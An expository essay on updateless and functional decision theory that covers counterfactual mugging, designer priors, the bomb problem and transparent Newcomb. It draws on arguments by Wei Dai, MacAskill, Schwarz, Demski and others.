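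*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a card game that is equivalent to counterfactual mugging but doesn't need a supernatural predictor. A player draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to an opponent. The opponent, who reasons well about the player, states a probability p that the card is high, and the player loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents if the opponent says one half. But if the player always shows low cards, the opponent knows that a hidden card is high, and the player loses a dollar whenever that happens. The average loss is then 50 cents a game, compared with 25 cents for always hiding the card. An agent that follows UDT therefore hides its low card, though at that moment it would do better to show it.

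### Two readings of an agent that pays

An agent that pays on heads knows it won't get the $10,000. In 2010 a LessWrong user asked what such an agent could be thinking and compared several answers.

On the usual reading, the agent cares about each possible world in proportion to how probable that world seemed to its builders when they wrote its code. It still cares as much about the tails world after learning that the coin landed heads.

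The user proposed another reading, in which the agent cares only about the actual world, and only about one thing there: whether its act gets the highest score under a fixed rule. This makes it a kind of deontologist, someone who judges acts by whether they follow the right rule and not by what comes of them. The rule is

```
score(act) = Σ  pr(world i) × u_i(how world i runs, given the act)
```

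where pr stands for the builders' probabilities and u_i for the value of what happens in world i. On the first reading, pr measures how much the agent cares about each world. On the second, the numbers are constants in a formula, and the agent need not treat them as beliefs about anything. The two agents behave identically on every input.

The user concluded that if the agent only wants to do what scores highest, Omega can take its $100 but cannot make it worse off by its own standards. The user also acknowledged that the rule is a sum over separate worlds, so it fits only agents that value what happens in each world independently of the others. Wei Dai's original utility function doesn't require this independence, because it covers combinations of histories.

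The second reading removes an apparent absurdity in UDT, because the agent doesn't have to pretend that the coin might have landed on tails. It can have accurate beliefs about the coin and still store its builder's old probabilities, much as it stores her division between program and data. But the agent then has no reason of its own for storing those numbers rather than others. The reason was the builder's, and it applied to her before the toss. After heads she is $100 poorer and, having seen the coin, may wish she had built a machine that refuses to pay.

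### A builder who did not know about the game

One participant in the 2009 discussion of Wei Dai's post tested this on a harder case. Omega starts a game of counterfactual mugging before the builder writes any code. The builder doesn't know about the game, but the finished agent does, and its inputs include the fact that Omega is waiting for $100. The participant asked whether the agent should pay.

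Wei Dai at first found the answer straightforward. The builder would think such a game very unlikely, but if it did happen, she would consider both results of the toss equally likely. The game's small probability reduces the values of paying and refusing by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which is larger, and the agent should pay.

The participant then asked what a builder who follows CDT would write. By the time she starts coding, Omega has already made her forecast. The builder's averages over the coin, given a game of this kind, are as follows:

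| | If Omega forecast "pay" | If Omega forecast "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| **Builder writes an agent that pays** | $5,050 | $50 |
| **Builder writes an agent that refuses** | $5,100 | $100 |

Refusing is worth $50 more in both columns, so she writes an agent that refuses. A good predictor has foreseen this, so the agent ends up with $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Wei Dai was discussing XDT, under which an AI does what its creator would want. He changed his answer when he understood that the prediction was made before the agent was coded. An XDT agent with this creator refuses.

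An agent that runs UDT and takes only its probabilities from the same builder would pay, because it considers everything that depends logically on its output, including a forecast that Omega could make before anyone had written the code. A builder who follows CDT would regard this payment as a fault to correct, although she would want the agent to pay if Omega made the forecast by reading the finished code. "Act from your builder's position" could mean using her probabilities or doing what she would have chosen. These lead to opposite actions here, and the designer reply doesn't specify which is intended.

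Soares and Fallenstein describe a case, which they call retro blackmail, in which the agent is its own builder. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost a wealthy AI system and himself $150 million each, unless the system pays him $100 million. He is cautious and will release it only if confident that the system will pay. He has a copy of the system's original code, and the system has since had a chance to modify itself.

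If the system follows CDT, it treats the researcher's model of the original code as a separate agent whose choice it can't affect. If that model is going to pay, the researcher will release the virus, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. So the system won't change itself into one that refuses to pay. If it is certain that the model will pay, it would spend $49 million to stop anyone from installing that change. A system that follows UDT reasons that the model will reach the same conclusion it does, so it refuses to pay. The researcher foresees this and never releases the virus.

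### Builders who were themselves built

Suppose one AI, Q, writes a second, R, which writes a third, S. The participant who raised the case of the ignorant builder suspected that S should sometimes act on Q's beliefs instead of R's, but couldn't turn this into a claim that anyone could prove or refute.

Suppose Q writes R before Omega tosses the coin, and R sees it land on heads before writing S. If R has updated on what it saw, it passes S a probability of 1 for heads. S then refuses to pay, even if it follows UDT perfectly, although Q would have wanted it to pay. If R also follows UDT, it keeps Q's probabilities and writes S to act on them, so S pays.

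The participant added that S also creates its own later states, and that its decisions shouldn't depend on which of its predecessors somebody labels a "creator". If so, "the builder's beliefs" could mean the beliefs of any stage in the series, from the first programmer to the agent a second ago. An agent that defers to its own state a second ago will behave almost exactly like one that updates, while an agent that defers to the first programmer needs her to have had usable beliefs about everything that followed.

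### Choosing a whole policy

Wei Dai's first version of UDT, now called UDT1, chooses the best output for the one input it has received. In 2010 he found a counterexample to his assumption that choosing each output this way would always produce the best behaviour overall.

Omega tells an agent that she has just copied it and has numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

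Copy 1 has to work out what its choice implies about copy 2's choice. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then both options are worth $10, and copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and may also choose A, in which case both get nothing. Neither assumption leads the copies to choose different options.

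In the revised version, UDT1.1, the agent sets its input aside and first compares complete policies:

| Policy | If numbered 1 | If numbered 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | $0 |
| Second | B | B | $0 |
| Third | A | B | $10 |
| Fourth | B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. The copies run the same search in the same order, so both select the third policy. Each copy looks at its own number only after selecting the policy, and then copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

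*UDT1.01*, a series of posts published in 2024 by the LessWrong user Diffractor, compares UDT1 and UDT1.1 to a game between an agent's possible selves, one for each situation it might face. All the players want the same outcome, but they can still get stuck at a combination of moves that no player can improve alone. In UDT1, each self looks for its own best move, while in UDT1.1 the selves agree on a plan before any of them knows which self it is.

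A designer is in the same position as the agent that compares policies. If she programmed the two copies by hand, she would write "if 1, then A; if 2, then B" without ever asking what copy 1 can infer about copy 2. Soares and Fallenstein also explain the choice of policies by asking what kind of agent we would want to build.

One commenter thought UDT1 needed no repair, because a builder could give the agent a sense of mathematical plausibility that happened to link the copies' outputs in the right way. The agent would then choose correctly. Another commenter called this cheating, because the builder would have picked the winning policy herself and then labeled it "mathematical intuition". In UDT1.1, the agent chooses a policy as part of its own calculation.

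A policy assigns an act to every possible input, so somebody must first decide what counts as an input. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) lists what one must specify before a UDT1 algorithm exists, including the set of inputs it might receive and the histories each world program might produce, "so far as the algorithm or its writers know". Soares and Fallenstein also take the set of possible observations as given. A policy can therefore cover a memory of breakfast only if the designer counted that memory as an input.

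The search also grows very quickly. Suppose an agent chooses between two acts at each step and makes one of two observations between steps. Over three steps it faces seven possible situations and has 128 policies to compare. Over five steps it has about two billion policies, and over ten about 9 × 10^307. No machine could check that many, so a real agent has to rely on shortcuts, which its builder has to choose.

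### A prior that the problem does not supply

Demski, who defends UDT, conceded a drawback in 2026. He considers problems in which the agent isn't misinformed, meaning that its probabilities after each observation match how often the outcomes actually occur. UDT defines a best procedure for each such problem but no single procedure that is best for all of them, because the procedure has to contain a prior and the problem doesn't supply one.

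Two counterfactual muggings illustrate this. The coin is fair in the first and lands on heads 99.5% of the time in the second, but the agent's input doesn't mention the bias. In both, the agent learns that the coin landed on heads and that Omega wants $100.

| Response to "heads" | Average with a fair coin | Average with the biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $5,050 | $50.50 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 |

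The agent gets the same input in both cases, so it can't pay in one and refuse in the other. Its response is better if its builder's prior suited the coin Omega used, and worse if not. An agent that follows CDT or EDT refuses in both cases. It needs only its current beliefs, plus causal information for CDT, and never needs to know how likely heads was, but it gives up $4,950 on average when the coin is fair.

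The prior must also cover beings that the agent never meets. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability of a visit from No-mega and 1 − p that of a visit from Omega. With a fair coin, the expected gain is 4,950 × (1 − p) from paying and 10,000 × p from refusing, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 33%. This holds even after the agent meets Omega, because No-mega rewards agents for what they would do in that situation. Two agents with the same evidence could therefore respond differently to the same Omega because one builder gave No-mega a higher prior probability.

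*UDT1.01* gives a more extreme example, in which one can describe, for any policy, an environment that rewards an agent for following that policy and punishes it for following any other. No agent can do well in all such environments, so a builder must leave some out or treat them as improbable. Diffractor complains that UDT1.1 needs an enormous amount of data about its environment, and that people put all of it into the problem description without explaining where it came from.

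Evidence gradually corrects a Bayesian's prior, but a UDT agent keeps using its original weights wherever somebody's behaviour depended on what it would do. Demski thinks this is a minor drawback if one already imagines agents as starting with a prior, as many formal models do, but a serious one for agents that come to describe the world in terms their starting beliefs lacked. One remedy he suggests is storing the prior separately from the agent's current beliefs, so that the agent can extend it later.

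### Inputs nobody planned for

The builder in the 2009 case didn't know that a game was going on, but she could have thought of the possibility and given it a tiny probability. Or she might never have thought of anything like it. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes an agent that behaves as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think of everything beforehand. It can work them out later, but only from a prior that includes the relevant situations. *Embedded Agency* therefore concludes that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A realistic agent has to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all its decisions.

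Diffractor counts any data that can affect what an agent does as an observation. An observation is plannable if the agent can decide in advance how to respond to it, and unplanned if the agent couldn't or didn't. Many unplanned observations come from the agent's own thinking. To choose a policy about war, for example, the agent has to estimate how its conduct in wartime affects the chance that war breaks out. That estimate changes what the agent does, just as a sensor reading would, but the policy doesn't specify a response to it.

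A builder could add such estimates to the list of inputs. The agent would then have to choose a response to every estimate it might make, which would require further estimates that aren't on the list. So the builder can plan more of the agent's behaviour, but some of its thinking will always fall outside the plan.

When an agent's knowledge of its environment arrives unplanned, its earlier and later selves can disagree about what its acts will affect. In a later post of *UDT1.01*, Diffractor asks which self's beliefs the agent should then use and rejects four candidates:

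- A self in another branch, such as one that saw tails, can't bind the agent to anything, and the agent may be unable to work out what that self believes.
- A future self has beliefs that the agent doesn't have yet.
- A recent self that already knows the result of the toss will see no reason to care about the other branch.
- A much earlier self would prefer to leave the decision to a later, better informed one.

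Diffractor's answer is that the agent acts on the beliefs of the latest self that could still make a commitment and hadn't yet learned the outcome. In the mugging, this is the agent just before it learned the result of the toss. If the agent didn't exist by then, the same rule would select the last builder who hadn't seen the coin. In the series of three AIs, that builder is Q if R looked at the coin before writing S, and R if it didn't. The rule gives builders no special status, since it selects one only when the agent was built too late to qualify.

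The resulting commitments are not absolute. Suppose an earlier self made a promise that it thought worth keeping even if someone would die as a result, and the agent later finds that keeping it would destroy the world. The agent may break the promise, because it weighs the earlier self's reasons against effects that the earlier self underestimated. Deciding later is usually better, since the later self can act on what it has learned. The exceptions are when the later self will predictably misjudge the consequences, or when it faces an opponent who can see a commitment made now but isn't clever enough to predict a later choice. Diffractor was still somewhat confused about how to tell these cases apart, and the proposal still relied on some strong assumptions.

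### Which mathematical facts belong in the prior

A builder can be uncertain about a mathematical fact as well as a coin toss. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, also from 2009, Nesov replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi. The digit has only one possible value, but someone who hasn't calculated it may not know what it is.

Suppose a builder with a slow computer must write a program that will face this version. Omega asks the program for $100 if the millionth digit of pi is even, and if the digit is odd, Omega gives it $10,000 provided it would have paid. The builder can't calculate the digit, but her program will be able to. If she writes a program that pays, she is in effect betting $100 that the digit is odd, with a prize of $10,000. At even odds the bet is worth $4,950, so she wants the program to pay. If the digit is even, the program must then pay $100 for the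 sake of a case that it can tell is logically impossible.

A commenter asked Nesov whether he would still pay if Omega used the 10,000th positive integer, or simply the number 0, instead of a digit of pi, and if not, what is special about pi. For the builder, the difference is that she knows what 0 is but doesn't know the digit. A builder with a faster computer would know the digit too, and if it was even, she would write a program that refuses to pay. The two builders' programs could be equally powerful and agree on every fact about pi, yet only the first builder's would pay.

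*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a 2013 post about a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that the agent inherit a "logical prior" from creators who couldn't calculate such digits. The agent would pay in the mugging but calculate the answer if offered an ordinary bet on the same digit, and the builder wants it to do both. In an ordinary $100 bet, an agent that guesses breaks even on average, while one that calculates wins $100 every time. The agent should therefore act on the builder's ignorance only when somebody's behaviour depended on what it would do, and it has to recognise those cases.

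The example may not be well defined. Suppose the digit is odd, and Omega has to predict what the agent would do after checking the digit and finding it even. But a correct check would show that it is odd. Omega could imagine that the check malfunctioned, but then she is predicting how the agent behaves when its reasoning has failed, which may be quite different from how it normally behaves.

Even if logical priors make sense, the builder has to decide how much mathematics to put in the agent's prior. If she includes too much, the agent will refuse deals she would have wanted it to accept, and if she includes too little, it won't be able to work out a policy. A LessWrong commenter described this as a choice about whose decision to follow. An agent that sets aside some of its knowledge is consulting a more ignorant agent, and there are many it could consult, including one that knows only what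 it and another agent both know. A designer can settle the matter by fixing the prior, but she has to do it before she knows which digits Omega will ask about.

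## The bomb problem, and whether a good design makes a rational choice

A designer who fixes an agent's policy in advance may build an agent that one day harms itself even though it knows it will gain nothing. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes such an agent and concludes that functional decision theory (FDT) can't be right. Defenders of FDT answer that the agent has a good design. Critics can accept this and still call its choice irrational, because they think decision theory is about choices, not designs.

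### A bomb in an open box

The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means slowly burning to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to decide what to put in Left. She would put in a bomb if she forecast that the agent would take Right, and nothing if she forecast Left. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion (10^24). She left a note explaining that she had forecast Right. The agent is alone in the universe and will never again face a choice that anybody has predicted, so it has no reputation to protect.

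An agent that follows CDT or EDT pays the $100, while one that follows FDT takes Left. When the FDT agent supposes that its procedure outputs "Left" in this situation, it also supposes that the simulation gave the same output and that the predictor therefore did not plant the bomb.

A designer who wrote the agent's program before the predictor ran her simulation would have a good reason to make it take Left. Let B be the amount in dollars that it is worth paying to avoid burning to death. If the agent takes Left even when it sees a bomb, the predictor almost always expects this and leaves the box empty, so the agent pays nothing. Once in 10^24 times she makes a mistake and the agent burns, which gives an average cost of B/10^24. An agent that takes Right when it sees a bomb pays $100 almost every time. It is therefore better to build the agent that takes Left when

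```
B / 10^24 < 100,   that is, when   B < 10^26
```

If the designer built 10^24 agents that take Left and 10^24 that take Right, on average one Left-taker would burn, and the Right-takers would pay about $10^26 in total.

For the agent that sees the bomb, Left costs B and Right costs $100, so Right is better if B is more than $100. For any B between $100 and $10^26, the designer should build an agent that takes Left, even though an agent that sees the bomb would be better off taking Right.

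MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain of the outcome of each option should choose the best one. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and an agent that follows FDT violates it here.

### What the simulation saw

The story leaves out a detail that affects the answer. In the comments below MacAskill's post, Wei Dai asks whether the simulated agent sees a bomb in Left. If it does, one can write the case as a short program, where S is the agent's program and the result is the box that the agent takes:

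```
def world(predictor_errs):
    forecast = S("bomb in Left")
    if predictor_errs:
        forecast = opposite(forecast)
    if forecast == "Right":
        return S("bomb in Left")
    else:
        return S("Left is empty")
```

If the simulated agent sees an empty box instead, the second line becomes `forecast = S("Left is empty")`. Any sensible agent takes Left when it is empty, so the designer only has to decide what her agent does when it sees a bomb:

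| Response to a bomb | Average cost if the simulation sees a bomb | Average cost if the simulation sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | B/10^24 | B/10^24 |
| Take Right | About $100 | $100/10^24 |

If the simulated agent sees an empty box, the real agent's response to a bomb doesn't affect the forecast. A real agent that sees a bomb can then conclude that the predictor made a mistake, and a UDT agent takes Right like everyone else. MacAskill's objection therefore works against UDT only if the simulated agent sees a bomb.

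Wei Dai points out that in that version, an agent that sees a bomb can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. Suppose it cares only about itself, whichever of the two it is. If it is the simulation, it will stop existing as soon as it has chosen, so the choice makes no difference to it. If it is real, taking Left will burn it. It should therefore take Right. But a UDT agent can't be selfish in this way, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which agent in them is "me". In effect, it has to care about its copies.

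Wei Dai thinks this may be a real fault in a theory for humans, who plausibly have such selfish values. He sees no reason to give an AI those values, so he considers UDT acceptable in this respect as a theory of how AIs should decide. Limiting the theory to designed agents helps here because a designer can choose what her agent wants.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog finds the appeal to simulations bizarre, because one can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and then a conscious agent knows that it is the real one. Another commenter on MacAskill's post suggested that the predictor might not need a simulation.

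### Whether the odds excuse the choice

In 2019 Demski compared an agent that complains about the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then calls the bet foolish. A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared MacAskill's argument to calling the passengers on a crashed plane morons for boarding it.

The horror of the example may also distort people's judgement. A commenter imagined a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning the person who presses it to death. The commenter thought most people wouldn't press it, although the designer accepts the same gamble when she builds an agent that takes Left. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, an agent that takes Left even when it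 sees the fine pays $10 on average, and one that takes Right when it sees the fine pays $99. Taking Left now sounds less insane, but an agent that sees the fine and takes Left still pays $1,000 when it could have paid $100.

In a case from Bentham's Bulldog, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time forecasts whether the agent, thirty years after waking up, would painfully cut off its own leg for no benefit. She wakes the agent only if she thinks it would. Of 1,000 agents built to cut off a leg, 999 wake up and later do it, while of 1,000 built to keep both legs, only one wakes up. A designer who values a leg at less than about 99.9% of the value of waking up should build the first kind. Unlike an agent that takes Left in the bomb problem, such an agent almost always ends up having to do the terrible thing, so its defenders can't call this bad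 luck. They have to say that cutting off the leg is rational even though the agent woke up thirty years earlier.

Other commenters objected to Guaranteed Payoffs directly. The principle also forbids the hitchhiker to pay the driver once she has reached the city, and anyone to keep a promise after it has stopped being useful. One commenter gave the example of an honest person accused of a crime. If she is innocent, she does better by saying so than by refusing to answer. But if she refuses to answer only when she is guilty, her silence reveals her guilt. To protect herself when she is guilty, she must also stay silent when she is innocent, even though she would do better then by speaking.

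In ordinary life, a critic can explain most of this by reputation, because people remember who kept a promise. MacAskill and Schwarz both rule out this explanation by stipulating that the agent will never be in a similar situation again. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. He thinks it would be insane to refuse, even if people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed.

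Yudkowsky and Soares work out a similar case with less extreme numbers. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless the agent pays $1,000. She starts the program only if she expects the agent to pay. Let e be the probability that she wrongly expects payment from an agent that would refuse. Refusing then costs e × $1,000,000 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an agent that follows FDT refuses if e is below 0.1% and pays if e is above it. If e is 0.09%, for example, refusing costs $900 on average. The agent then refuses even after it receives the blackmail letter, when it knows that this blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000.

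Schwarz admits that he can't prove from neutral premises that his judgement about such cases is right, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares can't prove theirs either.

### Good acts and good procedures

MacAskill thinks the two sides are partly arguing about different things. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* he distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act was right, from a decision procedure, which someone uses to choose. In chess, a player wins by checkmate, but a beginner does better by following rules such as not bringing out her queen too early than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by keeping promises out of habit than by calculating the effects of each one.

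CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts. MacAskill finds that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly praise FDT because agents that run it do well over their lifetimes. That is a reason to use FDT as a procedure, but an act that follows the best procedure can still be wrong.

MacAskill proposes global CDT to keep what is attractive about FDT. Under global CDT, one judges everything, including acts, characters, rules and programs, by its expected causal effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates, for example because other people can tell what she is like and treat her accordingly. In the bomb problem, the right program to write before the simulation is one that takes Left, but once the agent sees the bomb, the right act is to take Right. MacAskill sees no contradiction, since a rational disposition can produce an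 irrational act.

Global CDT is the theory of a designer who follows CDT, so it leaves out any link to forecasts made before the designer starts work. If the predictor has made the forecast by then, the right program under global CDT is one that takes Right.

One commenter suggested that FDT could be stated in causal terms. On this proposal, the right act is whatever an agent would do if it had been built by a designer who used CDT to choose the design and knew in advance which problem the agent would face. This avoids supposing that a mathematical function has a different output, because the designer's choice causes the behavior of both the agent and the predictor's simulation.

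But one of Schwarz's examples suggests that this isn't quite the same theory. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is certain that they would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't have children", the man would probably never have been born, so if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable. An engineer who could design the man today would have no reason to make him do this, since nothing she put into him could affect what his father did.

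Commenters objected that the father couldn't have made the same choice, and that if every generation had reasoned this way, no ancestor could have started the series. Schwarz replied that the man needs only some reason to believe his father made the same choice. If Schwarz is right, FDT sometimes calls for an act that neither the person nor a causally minded designer would want.

Bentham's Bulldog distinguishes acts from designs more sharply than MacAskill does. In June 2026 the blogger wrote that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, and that how to program an AI is an interesting but different question. On this view, anyone interested only in programming shouldn't claim to have a better decision theory than the philosophers do.

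Yudkowsky and Soares claim to have a better theory of rational choice, so they can't answer the objection by saying they were only advising engineers. They argue that a parent would be glad to hear that her daughter follows FDT, because people who follow it get more of what they want. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. MacAskill replies that which theory he would want his daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people there burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else.

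### What an engineer might build instead

Even as advice for engineers, FDT has competitors. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. With the payoffs used so far, suppose the agent values the other player's winnings as much as its own:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
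|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Whatever the other player does, this agent does better by cooperating, so it cooperates under plain CDT. To make an agent resist blackmail, the engineer could give it enough pride that it would rather suffer, and make the blackmailer suffer too, than pay. Neither agent needs to know what program it runs or who else runs it. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never occur.

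The caring agent may disappoint its designer, though. If she cares only about how much the agent itself wins, she would want it to defect against a stranger who always defects, and so earn 1. The caring agent cooperates and earns 0. A TDT agent would defect if it knew that the stranger's move wasn't linked to its own.

A commenter on Schwarz's post objected more generally that when an engineer changes what an agent wants in order to correct how it chooses, she gives up the distinction between goals and strategies, and with it any standard for judging decision theories. This matters more to someone looking for the correct theory than to an engineer who just wants her machine to behave well.

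MacAskill expects the best program not to look like any of the standard theories. He says he is very glad that he doesn't run CDT, EDT or FDT himself, because it could take him years to consider every act and every way the world might be, and he uses rough rules instead. He writes in the same critique that what we should put into an AI will be "far messier" than any of the three theories and will depend on the AI's surroundings and computing power.

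Someone who asks specifically about AI may also arrive at a different theory. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* proposes a version of CDT for artificial agents, called policy-based CDT, that gives special weight to predictors and simulations of what the agent does.

### Fair and unfair problems

An engineer wouldn't build an FDT agent for a world in which somebody punishes FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and point out that one can invent such a world for any theory. For example, a predictor could reward only agents that always choose the alphabetically first option, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good basis for decisions.

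Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on what it does, or would do, in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition. A problem that gave a million dollars to everyone who follows EDT would be unfair, as would one that rewarded people for what they would do in a different problem. They say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

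Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness exactly. Suppose somebody owns a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while a follower of CDT might win, even though the punishment depends only on how an agent acts. A fair comparison would test the CDT agent in a game where it must act differently from a copy of itself. They don't know a general way to translate problems from one theory to another like this.

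Schwarz thinks the definition already favours FDT. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because what the agent receives also depends on what is in the box, which it can no longer control. Schwarz accepts that FDT agents do better in many fair problems under one reading of "depends on", but he considers that reading peculiar and made to suit FDT. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point about the claim that FDT gets more utility. CDT gets the most utility if we count the utility that acts cause, and EDT does if we count the utility that acts are evidence for, so each side can win by its own standard.

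### How an agent comes to face a problem

Demski tries to find a standard that doesn't depend on such a choice of words. In his 2019 reply to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he says that anyone who states a decision problem should clearly specify how agents are put into it, which he calls the problem's construction. The construction of the bomb problem includes the simulation and the error rate, so by this standard we should judge an agent by how well it does over everything the construction might produce. MacAskill starts with the agent already looking at the bomb and leaves out everything else that could have happened.

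Demski developed the idea in 2026 by distinguishing three ways to think about decision theory. Someone who takes the advice stance imagines a person facing a choice and asks what to tell her. Someone who takes the design stance asks which decision procedure would choose well if we built an agent around it. Someone who takes the naturalist stance observes agents in the world, such as animals, and wants a theory that explains what they have in common.

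From the advice stance, a problem consists of what the agent believes, what it wants and which acts are available. Demski calls this a decision-point. From the design stance, a decision procedure is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an act. A decision problem is then a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. The problem can call the procedure more than once, as the program for the bomb calls S once for the forecast and once for the real choice, but it can't read the procedure's source code.

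This last rule captures part of what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by fairness, since if payoffs can't depend on reading an agent's code, an agent can't be rewarded just for following EDT. The rule still allows some problems they would call unfair, such as one that contains a fixed copy of Fiona's procedure and gives a lower payoff to any agent whose answer matches the copy's.

The difference between a decision-point and a decision problem is easiest to see in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The sums of money and the predictor's 99% accuracy stay the same, but she fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Any agent that finds box B empty takes both boxes, so the designs differ only in what the agent does when both are full:

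| On seeing both boxes full | How often box B is full | Average winnings | Winnings when box B is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | 99% | $990,010 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | 1% | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent that follows CDT or EDT takes both boxes, because it can see the million and taking box A as well brings another $1,000. An agent that follows FDT takes only box B. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, where many people think it is rational to pay. In both problems, somebody helps only those she expects to give up $1,000 afterwards.

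Demski compares average winnings to see how a procedure does in the problem as a whole. Schwarz would compare the winnings when box B is full. Replying to a comment on his post in 2019, he agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thought a more adequate test was which theory gives better results across many decision problems "no matter how these problems came about", but said he couldn't prove this to someone who disagreed.

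If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would take both full boxes never sees two full boxes, so Schwarz's test would credit it with winnings that it can't receive. Schwarz avoids this by considering only predictors who sometimes make mistakes. But even with the 99% predictor, agents that take both boxes get the chance to win the extra $1,000 only one time in a hundred.

### Problems that lie to the agent

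Defining problems as functions also lets Demski check whether a problem gives the agent false information. This may depend on the agent's procedure, so he calls a problem "calibrated" for the procedures that get accurate information from it.

In the smoking lesion problem, the agent is told that smokers are much more likely than other people to have the lesion. But if 20% of people have the lesion and everyone follows CDT, then everyone smokes, and the rate among smokers is also 20%. The agent's information is therefore either false or about people who choose differently from it. Demski doesn't think we can blame a procedure for how it handles a problem that misinforms it. Yudkowsky and Soares used the smoking lesion problem to criticise EDT, but they also call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

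Transparent Newcomb passes the test. We can put any procedure into it, run the predictor, and truthfully tell the agent what is in the boxes. If we judge each procedure by its average winnings, the agent should take one box.

When the predictor imagines the agent looking at two full boxes, the imagined agent believes it sees boxes that aren't there. Demski also considers a stricter rule, under which the agent must know that it may be only part of the predictor's forecast and have accurate probabilities for this. An agent that updates on everything it sees can then sometimes find the choice that works best overall, because it takes into account that it might be influencing the forecast. Demski prefers the looser rule, which favours UDT, because it seems to allow more problems. But he says he might come to think both rules allow the same problems, so the design stance may not favour UDT over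 every theory in which the agent updates.

A designer's way of thinking also excludes some agents who want advice. The philosopher David Lewis, who defended CDT, thought that decision theory should also apply to partly rational people, such as those who don't know their own minds. Demski answers that a designer has no reason to build such flaws into an agent. Excluding such people makes the theory less general, because they still have to make decisions, such as whether to smoke.

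### One question or two

Demski disagrees with the many people who would settle the dispute by saying that UDT finds the best policy and CDT finds the best act, so the two theories answer different questions. He thinks that the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should take the best acts.

Demski can't establish this from the design stance alone. If we judge a procedure by how well it does on average, one box is the right answer, but a critic like Schwarz doesn't accept that standard. Demski therefore also argues from the naturalist stance. The parts of an agent work together. For example, a shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and a heart pumps blood for the rest of the body. He argues that an agent's decisions at different times should also serve a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't make them work against each other.

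In transparent Newcomb, CDT gives an agent conflicting advice before and after the forecast. Before the forecast, a CDT agent would pay up to $979,010 for a device that stopped it from taking both full boxes, which is the difference between its average winnings with and without the device. Once it saw the full boxes, it would pay up to $1,000 to have the device removed. An FDT agent doesn't need the device. It also wouldn't pay to avoid seeing what is in box B, which Yudkowsky and Soares say an EDT agent would do.

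This is a good argument that one agent's acts should fit together, but it doesn't settle what goal they should serve. Demski allows that an agent might care only about what happens in the actual world, including whichever way Omega's coin really landed. Such an agent could refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging without working against itself. Similarly, an agent that sees the bomb could presumably say that it wants to stay alive in the world where there is a bomb and doesn't care about saving $100 in the worlds where there isn't one.

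The designer reply doesn't help here. Suppose an engineer built the agent in the bomb problem, recorded which part of it is the program, and gave it a prior, which is everything the reply asks a designer to supply. The agent knows that the simulation ran the same program, but it still sees a bomb that will burn it if it takes Left. The design answers Hanson's objection that an agent can't tell what its program is, because this agent can. But MacAskill objects that the agent shouldn't take Left even though it was right to design its program to do so, and he can make that objection about any agent, however carefully designed.

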